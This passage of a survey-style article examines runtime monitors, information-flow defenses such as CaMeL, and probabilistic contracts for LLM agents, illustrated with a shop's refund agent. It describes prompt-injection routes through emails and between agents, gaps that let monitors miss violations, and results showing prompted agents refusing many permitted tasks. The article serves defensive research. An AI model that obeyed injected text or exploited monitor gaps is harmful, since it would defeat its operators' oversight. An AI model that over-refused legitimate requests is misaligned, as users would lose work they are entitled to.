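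- IDLE: the assumption has failed for good, so the contract no longer binds the agent.
- ACTIVE: neither has happened.

In one of the researchers' examples, the agent needs approval before any refund and may refund at most 42 dollars. After the approval arrives, the agent proposes refunding 50 dollars, and the verdict changes to FAIL before the payment goes out. If a contract requires a confirmation after each refund, the verdict stays ACTIVE while the confirmation is outstanding. At the end of the session, ContrAgent reminds the agent to send the confirmation, and the verdict becomes FAIL if the agent still doesn't send it.

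By default, ContrAgent blocks an offending call and tells the agent why, for instance that it has to check the policy first. A contract can also specify a safe replacement or refer the case to a person. A language model helps draft the contracts and people review them, but ContrAgent checks calls against them without using a model.

The main live experiment used SOPBench, a benchmark in which customer-service agents must follow written procedures. Xiao and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks in each of seven domains, including banking, hotels and healthcare. The procedures permit some tasks and forbid others.

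| | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

The prompt and the second model made the agent safer, but their main drawback was the refusal of legitimate requests. For procedures with ten or more rules, the agent with the procedure in its prompt completed only 18 per cent of permitted tasks, while the agent using ContrAgent completed all of them. When the researchers switched to a weaker model, the prompt's safety score fell from 94 to 45 per cent. ContrAgent's score stayed at 98 per cent, although its agent completed only 68 per cent of permitted tasks.

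These are good conditions for a monitor, because the benchmark supplies explicit rules and the researchers built the contracts from them. The same contracts did less well on recorded runs from 23 models, catching about 75 per cent of 5,435 unsafe runs. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to gaps in the contracts. Correcting the most influential fact the monitor used raised the figure by only 0.3 points. Two of the three researchers also work at Sponsio Labs, whose open-source monitor was the starting point for ContrAgent.

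Counting violations can mislead if the rules differ in importance. On another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 completed 25 to 60 per cent of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but none without breaking a rule. It mostly broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, it completed 59, 26 and 19 per cent of tasks reliably and without violations in the three domains.

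### VIGIL and rules that span several steps

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for *skills*, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people add to an agent. Claude Opus 4.6 translates the rules in each skill's English documentation into a formal language, and a solver then compares each proposed action with the history of the run.

One example is a program that finds moving objects in video from a car. A rule requires the agent to validate intermediate results before using them. The agent used its estimate of the camera's motion without validating it, and validated only the final output. Each call was acceptable on its own, so a monitor could detect the missing validation only from the history.

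The researchers tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule. AgentSpec and Progent, two of the systems they compared it with, decide on each action as the agent proposes it.

| | Violations caught, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge of the whole run | 48 | 5 |

The type of violation affects these scores a great deal. On two benchmarks where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL's lead over the next-best system almost disappeared. *Position* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites a result in which AgentSpec prevented more than 90 per cent of unsafe runs by coding agents. VIGIL and ContrAgent can't be ranked on the published figures because the main tests used different tasks and measures.

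The two main causes of VIGIL's errors were actions missing from the monitor's record and mistakes in translating rules. In one run that it missed, the agent called a script that created an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file before anything had checked the archive. The monitor recorded only the call to the script, which is the kind of gap Schneider had warned about. In one false alarm, the translation of a rule about *bulk* changes to a calendar omitted the word "bulk", so the monitor flagged the agent for moving a single appointment.

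### When a model supplies the facts

A monitor can read the amount of a refund from the tool call. If the shop adds the rule "no refund unless the goods arrived damaged", the monitor also needs information about the condition of the goods on arrival.

The monitor in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) has a separate *labelling function*, which takes everything that has happened so far and returns the facts that are now true. The rest of the monitor uses these facts to rewrite the rule as whatever remains to be done. For example, "pick up the parcel and later put it down" becomes "put it down" once the agent has picked up the parcel.

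Their theorem states that if the monitor reports a violation, no continuation of the run can satisfy the rule. But the theorem requires a perfect labelling function, one that never returns a false fact or misses a relevant one. A language model doesn't meet that condition, so if one supplies the fact about damage, the shop's guarantee becomes "no refund unless the labelling model reported damage". This guarantee holds however inaccurate the model is, but it doesn't protect the shop from customers who can get the model to report damage falsely.

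Alamdari and colleagues measured how accurately six models labelled facts in three simulated environments. Accuracy was 98 to 99 per cent for science experiments and 87 to 99 per cent for a cooking game, but only 77 to 79 per cent for planning deliveries by lorry. They call the models "highly effective" at labelling, which seems too strong for the delivery results. A larger model might not improve those results much, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78 per cent and a small Qwen model scored 77.

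Even so, small models that only labelled facts and left the rest to logic matched or beat much larger models that judged whole logs. Giving the judges the correct facts didn't reliably improve their verdicts, so a large part of their difficulty was reasoning about the order of events. In artificial logs, smaller models started to fail when two related events were about ten steps apart. Leading models handled simple rules but also did worse on complicated ones.

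In these experiments, a program could determine the labelled facts exactly from the simulation, but the shop can't tell from an email whether the mug arrived broken. Bensalem and colleagues point out that the facts needed for safety become available at different times. The shop's policy is known before the agent acts, but the condition of the mug may become clear only when the parcel comes back. The shop could therefore change the rule to "no refund before the warehouse has recorded the damage". The monitor could check that entry without a model, but honest customers would wait longer for their money.

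### Requirements on sets of runs

Even with perfect labels, a runtime monitor could not guarantee some requirements, because those requirements concern several runs at once. Suppose the shop keeps a secret list of customers it suspects of fraud, and the agent must not reveal who is on it. When the agent grants a refund, it may promise the money in either three days or five, and either promise is acceptable for any customer.

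An agent that chooses between the two promises at random meets these requirements. Now suppose it promises five days to customers on the list and three days to everyone else. Each reply is still acceptable, but anyone who discovers the pattern can tell who is on the list. A monitor that examines one conversation can't detect the leak, which appears only in a comparison between conversations.

Clarkson and Schneider give the general theory in *Hyperproperties* (2009). Let T be the set of all runs a system can produce. An ordinary requirement is a set P of acceptable runs, and the system meets it if T ⊆ P. A *hyperproperty* is a set H of acceptable sets of runs, and the system meets it if T ∈ H.

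Refinement leaves a smaller set of runs, T′ ⊆ T. It preserves every ordinary requirement, as Leroy's argument about specifications showed, but T ∈ H doesn't imply T′ ∈ H. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. A system that always outputs the secret bit is a refinement of the first, since the first allowed that output, but it reveals the secret. Researchers call this the refinement paradox.

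The paradox limits what a verified compiler guarantees. Leroy's specifications apply to one behaviour at a time, so they can't express secrecy. Namjoshi and Tabajara (2019), in *Witnessing Secure Compilation*, note that standard optimisations can weaken a program's security even when they preserve its input-output behaviour. They extend translation validation to compare multiple runs, so a successful check also covers the security property.

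Refinement preserves hyperproperties for which every subset of an acceptable system is also acceptable. One example is "any two runs with the same public inputs look the same to the public", because removing runs can't create a pair that differs. This requirement is stricter than the original and would forbid the agent from choosing its promise at random.

A verifier can treat two copies of the system as one larger system, which turns this requirement into an ordinary safety property of the pair. The shop could run a test on the same principle by giving the agent the same email twice with the sampler's seed fixed, once with the customer on the list and once with the customer off it. Not giving the agent access to the list would be simpler.

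Averages over all runs are hyperproperties too. An agent that has just made a mistake may still satisfy "at most one refund in a hundred goes to a customer whose goods were intact". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes that standard temporal logic returns only yes or no, whereas the safety of an agent with random behaviour is a matter of probability. A monitor could track the rate over the last thousand refunds if it had reliable facts about damage, but *SoK* (2026) points out that this needs a logic with arithmetic.

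### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

A monitor can prevent some leaks by enforcing a stricter rule about single runs. In Schneider's example, a program may not send any message after it has read a file. This rule also blocks harmless messages. Information-flow control is more precise because it labels each piece of data by origin and restricts where the data may go based on that label. In an agent, the same technique can limit the influence of an injected instruction.

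CaMeL, a design from 2025, combines such labels with a separation between two models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which presents a successor, describes how it works:

1. A planning model reads only the trusted request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program determines which tools the agent may call and in what order.
2. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text. It has no tools, and the program uses it like a function, for example to find an order number in an email.
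3. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, policies written in ordinary code examine these records and can block the call.

The separation protects the choice of tools, and the policies protect the values passed to them. Without the policies, an injected instruction could still change the address a planned email is sent to.

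*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) states that untrusted text can't cause any call that the planner didn't plan, provided that the quarantined model doesn't control which way the program branches. The shop can't fully meet this condition, because its program has to contain a line like "if the email reports damage, issue the refund". The remaining guarantee is that the agent makes no call outside the program. An email can't make the agent export the customer database if the program contains no such call, but an email that falsely reports damage can still trigger a refund.

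CaMeL also restores an advantage of compilers over interpreters. The plan exists as a program before any model reads the email, so a tool can examine all the plan's possible runs in advance, which a monitor can't do. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic for such checks, including those of liveness properties.

Label tracking can miss information revealed by a branch the program doesn't take, a gap that *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes in CaMeL. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" if a secret condition is true. When the condition is false, the program skips the change and CaMeL doesn't label the variable as secret, although the value "no" reveals that the condition is false. Many information-flow systems tolerate a leak of one bit per run, but a program that repeats this pattern can leak more.

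*The LLMbda Calculus* reports strong results for CaMeL and a related system, FIDES, on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides injected instructions in emails, calendars and search results. Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent, which uses a simpler form of tracking, on the same benchmark. It treats a value as untrusted if the value first appears in a tool's output, and blocks actions aimed at untrusted values that are not on a list of legitimate targets. In recorded runs of GPT-4o, this reduced the attack success rate from 47.7 to 11.1 per cent, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 72.6 to 71.8 per cent. A classifier that looked for injected text reduced the attack success rate further, to 8 per cent, but the agent then completed only 41.9 per cent of ordinary tasks.

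The list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, and a real shop has no such list. Another version of ContrAgent reduced successful attacks to 0.8 per cent, but the researchers had derived its contracts from the same attacks, so that figure is weak evidence about new attacks. Across all the models tested, 82 per cent of the attacks that the first version missed involved no harmful tool call. Some only distracted the agent or changed its answer, which a monitor of tool calls doesn't cover.

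Using several agents creates another route for injected instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an attack in which text in a database passes from one agent to another, whose planner treats it as trusted. The paper extends CaMeL's separation to groups of agents.

CaMeL's design doesn't suit tasks in which the untrusted text has to determine the plan. If a customer emails the shop to ask it to combine two orders, cancel a third and send everything to a neighbour, the planner can't write the right program without reading the email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models become better at planning. That is plausible for requests a good planner could foresee. For other requests, the shop would have to involve an employee, or let a model that has read the email choose the actions and rely on the monitor's rules to limit the damage.

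## Do partial guarantees survive when components are combined?

The shop may have several safeguards: a contract on each call to the model, a second model that examines customers' photographs, and a monitor that adds up refunds. Each can have its own guarantee, but the owner wants to know how reliable they are together. Compiler writers had to answer a similar question because most programs are built from separately compiled parts.

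### Linking separately compiled code

Programmers usually compile each file of a program separately. A linker then joins the results with libraries that somebody else compiled earlier, sometimes from another language. The early compiler correctness theorems covered only complete programs. *The Next 700 Compiler Correctness Theorems* (Patterson and Ahmed, 2019) points out that such a theorem does not apply when a program links against the C standard library, as most C programs do.

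This gap allowed a real bug in CompCert 2.4, which Kang, Kim and colleagues describe in *Lightweight Verification of Separate Compilation*. The bug appeared only when a program had more than one file. Suppose one file sets x to 1, writes 0 through a constant pointer that another file defines, and prints x + x. The pointer holds the address of x, so the program should print 0, but the version CompCert compiled printed 2. While compiling the first file, CompCert made an assumption about constants from other files that was safe only for single-file programs. The original theorem was still true because it didn't cover this case.

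A theorem for separate compilation has to meet two demands. Write T ≼ S for "the compiled module T refines the source module S", and + for linking. Refinement must survive linking:

T₁ ≼ S₁ and T₂ ≼ S₂ ⇒ T₁ + T₂ ≼ S₁ + S₂

It must also chain from one compiler pass to the next, through an intermediate version I:

T ≼ I and I ≼ S ⇒ T ≼ S

*Pilsner*, by Neis, Hur and colleagues, calls these properties modularity and transitivity. Transitivity is easy to prove for complete programs, but finding a relation between single modules that has both properties is much harder. The proofs for their compiler, which translates a fairly small language, took several person-years and more than 55,000 lines of Coq. Because of these proofs, programmers can link the compiler's output with code from a different verified compiler, or with handwritten machine code that has been proved to refine a source module.

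Kang and colleagues needed far less work because they required every file to go through the same compiler. Of CompCert's 19 passes at the time, 13 processed each file independently, so compiling and then linking gave the same result as linking and then compiling. The existing proofs for these passes needed almost no changes. The whole adaptation took less than two person-months, and CompCert adopted it in version 2.7. Among the extensions that allow more, *Compositional CompCert* covers calls between modules that share memory, and *CompCertM*, by Song, Cho and colleagues, adds handwritten assembly.

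Patterson and Ahmed therefore advise people to ask what code a compiler's theorem allows them to link with, and what they have to check about that code first. The shop should ask the same about its safeguards. If it later installs a separate program that issues refunds for returned parcels, the refund agent's monitor won't detect those refunds, and the two programs may refund the same order twice even if each keeps to its own limits.

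### How failure rates combine

A chain of exact proofs doesn't weaken as it gets longer, but a chain of components that sometimes fail usually does.

Suppose each email passes through five components, each component fails in at most 2 per cent of runs, and the system fails if any of them does. Write Fᵢ for a failure of component i. Then

P(F₁ or F₂ or … or F₅) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(F₅) = 10 per cent

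This limit holds regardless of how the failures are related. If they are independent, the system fails in 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent, of runs. If all five components fail on the same emails, it fails in only 2 per cent. With 50 such components, the upper limit reaches 100 per cent, so it guarantees nothing.

Now suppose two models examine each photograph, and the shop pays only if neither flags the claim. Each model misses 5 per cent of false claims. A false claim gets through only if both models miss it, so the more their misses overlap, the more false claims the shop now pays.

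| How the failures are related | Five components in a chain: at least one fails | Two checks: both miss |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 10% | 0% |
| They are independent | 9.6% | 0.25% |
| They coincide completely | 2% | 5% |

The independence assumption changes the worst case for the chain by less than half a percentage point, but it can make the system with two checks look twenty times safer than it is. The owner would expect two or three out of 1,000 false claims to get through, when the real number could be 50.

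### Do copies of a model fail together?

If the same model runs both checks, which is cheap and convenient, the two copies may well miss the same claims. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how often agents fail together on retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or screening names against a watchlist. Ordinary code scored the results. In each test, one agent passed its work to a second. The first always ran on the same small Mistral model, while the second ran on that model, another Mistral model, or a Google model. Each combination handled 6,000 tasks.

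| Second agent's model | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, measured | Both fail, as a share of tasks where either fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39% | 37% | 15% | 36% | 90% |
| Another model, same company | 39% | 51% | 20% | 38% | 74% |
| Another company's model | 38% | 37% | 14% | 33% | 79% |

The handover can't be the main cause of this overlap, though it could cause some of it, because a mistake by the first agent gives the second a bad starting point. In another arrangement, where copies of the model worked on the same tasks without seeing each other's output, both failed on 83 to 85 per cent of the tasks where either did.

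Using a different model reduced the overlap only slightly. Some tasks are probably harder than others, so even unrelated models would often fail on the same ones. The researchers had predicted that a model from another company would help more than a second model from the same company, but found no consistent evidence of this. The lower figure of 74 per cent is misleading here, because the other Mistral model was weaker and often failed alone. After they adjusted for how often each model fails, the difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant. They acknowledge choosing that adjustment after seeing the data, but their original measure also showed more overlap between copies than between different models.

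The Mistral model fails far more often than current leading models. When Grok 4.5 took over as the first agent, it failed on 1.7 per cent of tasks and the second agent failed on 5.9 per cent. If their failures were independent, both agents would fail on 0.1 per cent of tasks, but both failed on 1.7 per cent. The handover might explain the whole difference in this arrangement.

The experiment is indirect evidence about duplicate checks, because these agents were doing tasks rather than looking for each other's mistakes. It still gives the shop good reason to measure how often both checks miss the same claim before multiplying their miss rates.

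### A bound without independence

Without information about how often components succeed together, a guarantee for several of them can quickly become useless. Four components that each succeed 75 per cent of the time may never all succeed on the same task. Bhardwaj and colleagues get a better bound by also measuring how often pairs and groups of three succeed together. Four components have 16 possible combinations of success and failure. A standard optimisation method assigns probabilities to these combinations to find the lowest probability of joint success that fits the measurements, within their margins of error. The true probability of joint success is at least this minimum, with 95 per cent confidence.

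A test of this method used 717 tasks and four copies of the Mistral model. Measurements of single components and pairs guaranteed that all four would succeed on at least 25 per cent of tasks. Adding measurements of groups of three raised this minimum to 41 per cent. All four actually succeeded on 53 per cent, and an ordinary lower confidence limit for that count would be about 50 per cent. A team that can run the whole system should therefore do so and count the failures. The method is for teams that have only tested the components in smaller groups.

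Filling the gap with a statistical model of how failures overlap can give misleading results, and more data can make them worse. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed a three-component system whose single and pairwise success rates fitted a common model perfectly. The model's estimate of the chance that all three components succeed was 39 per cent, but the true chance was 33 per cent. A lower limit with 95 per cent confidence should be below the true value in about 95 per cent of repetitions. The model's limit was below it in 36 per cent of repetitions with 250 runs, and in only 1 per cent with 2,000 runs, because the additional data narrowed the margin of error around the wrong number.

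### Contracts that hold with a probability

An ordinary contract states what must be true before and after a component runs. A probabilistic assume-guarantee contract adds how often it has to hold. It consists of an assumption A about the component's surroundings, a guarantee G about its behaviour, and a probability p. A run breaks the contract only if A is true and G is false, and the component meets the contract if

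P(A ⇒ G) ≥ p

A high p can be misleading when A is rarely true. Suppose A is "the customer attached a photograph", which is true of 10 per cent of emails, and the component misjudges half of those photographs. It breaks the contract in only 5 per cent of runs, so p is 95 per cent. P(G | A), the probability of G when A is true, measures how well the component judges photographs, and here it is 50 per cent.

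The contracts of Bhardwaj and colleagues also allow for temporary lapses. They divide an agent's rules into hard ones, which it must never break, and soft ones, which it may break for a short time. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies a contract if two statements each hold with a probability of at least p, given that the preconditions are true:

- the agent obeys every hard rule throughout the session;
- whenever the share of soft rules it obeys falls below 1 − δ, that share recovers to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

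The shop might make the 100-euro limit a hard rule and add ten soft rules about tone and clarity. With δ = 0.2 and k = 3, the agent may break two soft rules at any time, and more if it recovers within three steps. With p = 0.99, up to 1 per cent of sessions can still include a refund above the limit. A monitor such as ContrAgent can block these refunds every time, so a probabilistic guarantee is better suited to rules that code can't enforce.

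### A case with a simulator

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines probabilistic contracts for cars, drones and similar machines. Evidence for a contract can be a proof in Lean, a set of simulated runs, or an assumption the user states explicitly. If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold together with a probability of at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. As before, this bound comes from adding the failure rates, so the components' failures needn't be independent. The tool does assume that the pieces of evidence are independent, for example because each comes from a separate set of simulations.

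One example is a car that brakes automatically when it gets too close to the car ahead. It measures the distance with radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the middle reading. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy in clear air. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are accurate, so the middle one must be accurate too. Vin and colleagues proved this. The proof covered 35 per cent of the simulated situations, and they used all their testing time on the rest.

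With the proof, eight hours of simulation guaranteed that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59 per cent. Testing the whole car for the same time without the proof guaranteed at least 91.55 per cent. For a drone that flies along a wall in wind, the figures were 99.81 per cent with the proof and 99.61 per cent without it.

The improvement depends on assuming that the manufacturers' guarantees are true, which the tests of the whole car did not require. If one of the guarantees is false, the higher figure may be wrong. Vin and colleagues also state that their results apply to the simulated system, and leave the difference between simulation and reality for later work. But they could describe the traffic and weather precisely and simulate as many new situations as they needed. The shop has no comparable simulator for its customers. It could have a model invent thousands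 of complaints, but the failure rate on those would apply only to similar complaints.

### Three layers of checks

In a position paper from May 2026, Bensalem and colleagues argue that a safe agent needs at least three probabilistic contracts in sequence, because the facts each check depends on become available at different times. In their example, a carer tells a care-home robot to visit three rooms, check whether the residents are drinking enough, and leave them alone during rest periods.

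1. The *user layer* compares the robot's plan with the carer's request and the home's rules before the robot observes anything.
2. The *operational layer* uses sensors to decide whether current conditions are among those for which somebody has certified the robot. It cancels one visit because a medical procedure is taking place in the room.
3. The *functional layer* watches the robot's movements and limits the force of its arm.

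Each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. If U, O and F mean that the three layers do their jobs, the probability that the whole system is safe is

P(U) × P(O | U) × P(F | U and O)

This formula is exact and doesn't require independence. The second factor is how often the operational layer succeeds when the user layer has succeeded. The same approach applies to the chain of five components. If each fails in at most 2 per cent of the runs in which all earlier components worked, the chain fails in at most 9.6 per cent of runs, whether or not the failures are independent.

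Bensalem and colleagues argue that a single program performing all three checks at the right times would still have three layers, but the boundaries between them would be hidden and nobody could measure each layer's failure rate separately. That is a good reason to keep the checks separate and record their results. The case for exactly three checks is weaker, because the number depends on how one groups the facts. The refund agent, for example, has no moving arm to control, so the shop might need only two checks, one on the proposed refund and another at the moment of payment.

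The paper has no experiments, and one of its formulas is wrong. Its example assumes success rates of 95, 90 and 92 per cent for the three layers. The failure rates add up to 23 per cent, so the system is safe at least 77 per cent of the time. Bensalem and colleagues then add to this figure the rates at which pairs of layers fail together, and present the result as a better lower bound. It is actually an upper bound. In their example it gives 83.0 per cent, when the exact figure is 82.6.

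### When the inputs change

All measured probabilities apply only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose the refund agent makes the wrong decision on 1 per cent of honest emails and 40 per cent of deceptive ones. If one test email in a hundred is deceptive, the shop measures an error rate of 1.4 per cent. If customers learn that deception often works and a fifth of all emails become deceptive, the error rate rises to 8.8 per cent, although the agent hasn't changed. A shop that measured the two rates separately could predict this rise, but it would have no rate for a new kind of deception.

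A new version of the model also needs new measurements, even if the contracts stay the same. Bhardwaj and colleagues limit every guarantee to a specific mix of tasks, set of model versions and arrangement of agents, and they can't say how quickly the guarantees weaken as the tasks drift. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time, the shop needs 299 test runs without a failure. To show a success rate of at least 99.9 per cent, it needs 2,995.

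One reply is to keep testing while the system is in use. Ordinary confidence limits don't allow for people checking the results every day and stopping when they like what they see. Bhardwaj and colleagues use an *anytime-valid* test, which allows for this. The test works like a series of bets against the claim that the agent's chance of success is never above 80 per cent. The betting starts with one imaginary euro. With a suitable stake, each success multiplies the money by 1.125 and each failure halves it. If the claim is true, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 euros is at most 5 per cent. If the agent never fails, the money reaches 20 euros after 26 runs. The runs needn't be independent, as long as the claim covers the chance of success on each run given all the earlier ones.

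Reaching 20 euros is evidence that the agent's chance of success was above 80 per cent at some point, but the agent may have got worse since. Bhardwaj and colleagues demonstrated this by following a successful test with 340 failures in a row, after which the certificate was still valid, as follows from the mathematics.

To notice a decline, the shop could bet the other way, against the claim that the agent fails at most 2 per cent of the time. It might multiply the money by 5.9 after each failure and by 0.9 after each success. The alarm would come only after failures had happened, but two close together at the start would trigger it. After a long run of successes, so little money would be left that many failures could pass unnoticed, so the shop would have to restart the test regularly and accept more false alarms.

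Another reply is to state the assumptions behind a measured rate and monitor them, as the care robot's operational layer does. The shop might have tested its agent only on emails in English, about a single order, with one named version of the model. Ordinary code can check the number of orders and the version name that the provider reports, and simple software can recognise the language. Anything outside these conditions would go to an employee. This catches many accidental changes, but a dishonest customer can easily write in English about a single order. The most important assumption is that customers lie no more often than they did during the test, and code can't check that from the emails.

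Bensalem and colleagues also propose *robust* contracts, in which a small violation of an assumption weakens the guarantee only a little. This works for quantities such as speed, where engineers can measure how far a value is from the permitted range. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has a suitable measure for the meaning of texts. A one-word difference can determine whether a customer should get a refund, as with "The mug arrived broken" and "The mug never arrived broken."

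More basically, continuous tests require someone to find out whether each decision was right. The shop could ask a randomly chosen 2 per cent of refunded customers to return the goods at its expense. This would give it a small but current sample of refunds, including any new kinds of fraud. Customers who made false claims would probably not send anything, so the shop would have to count every missing parcel as a wrong refund.
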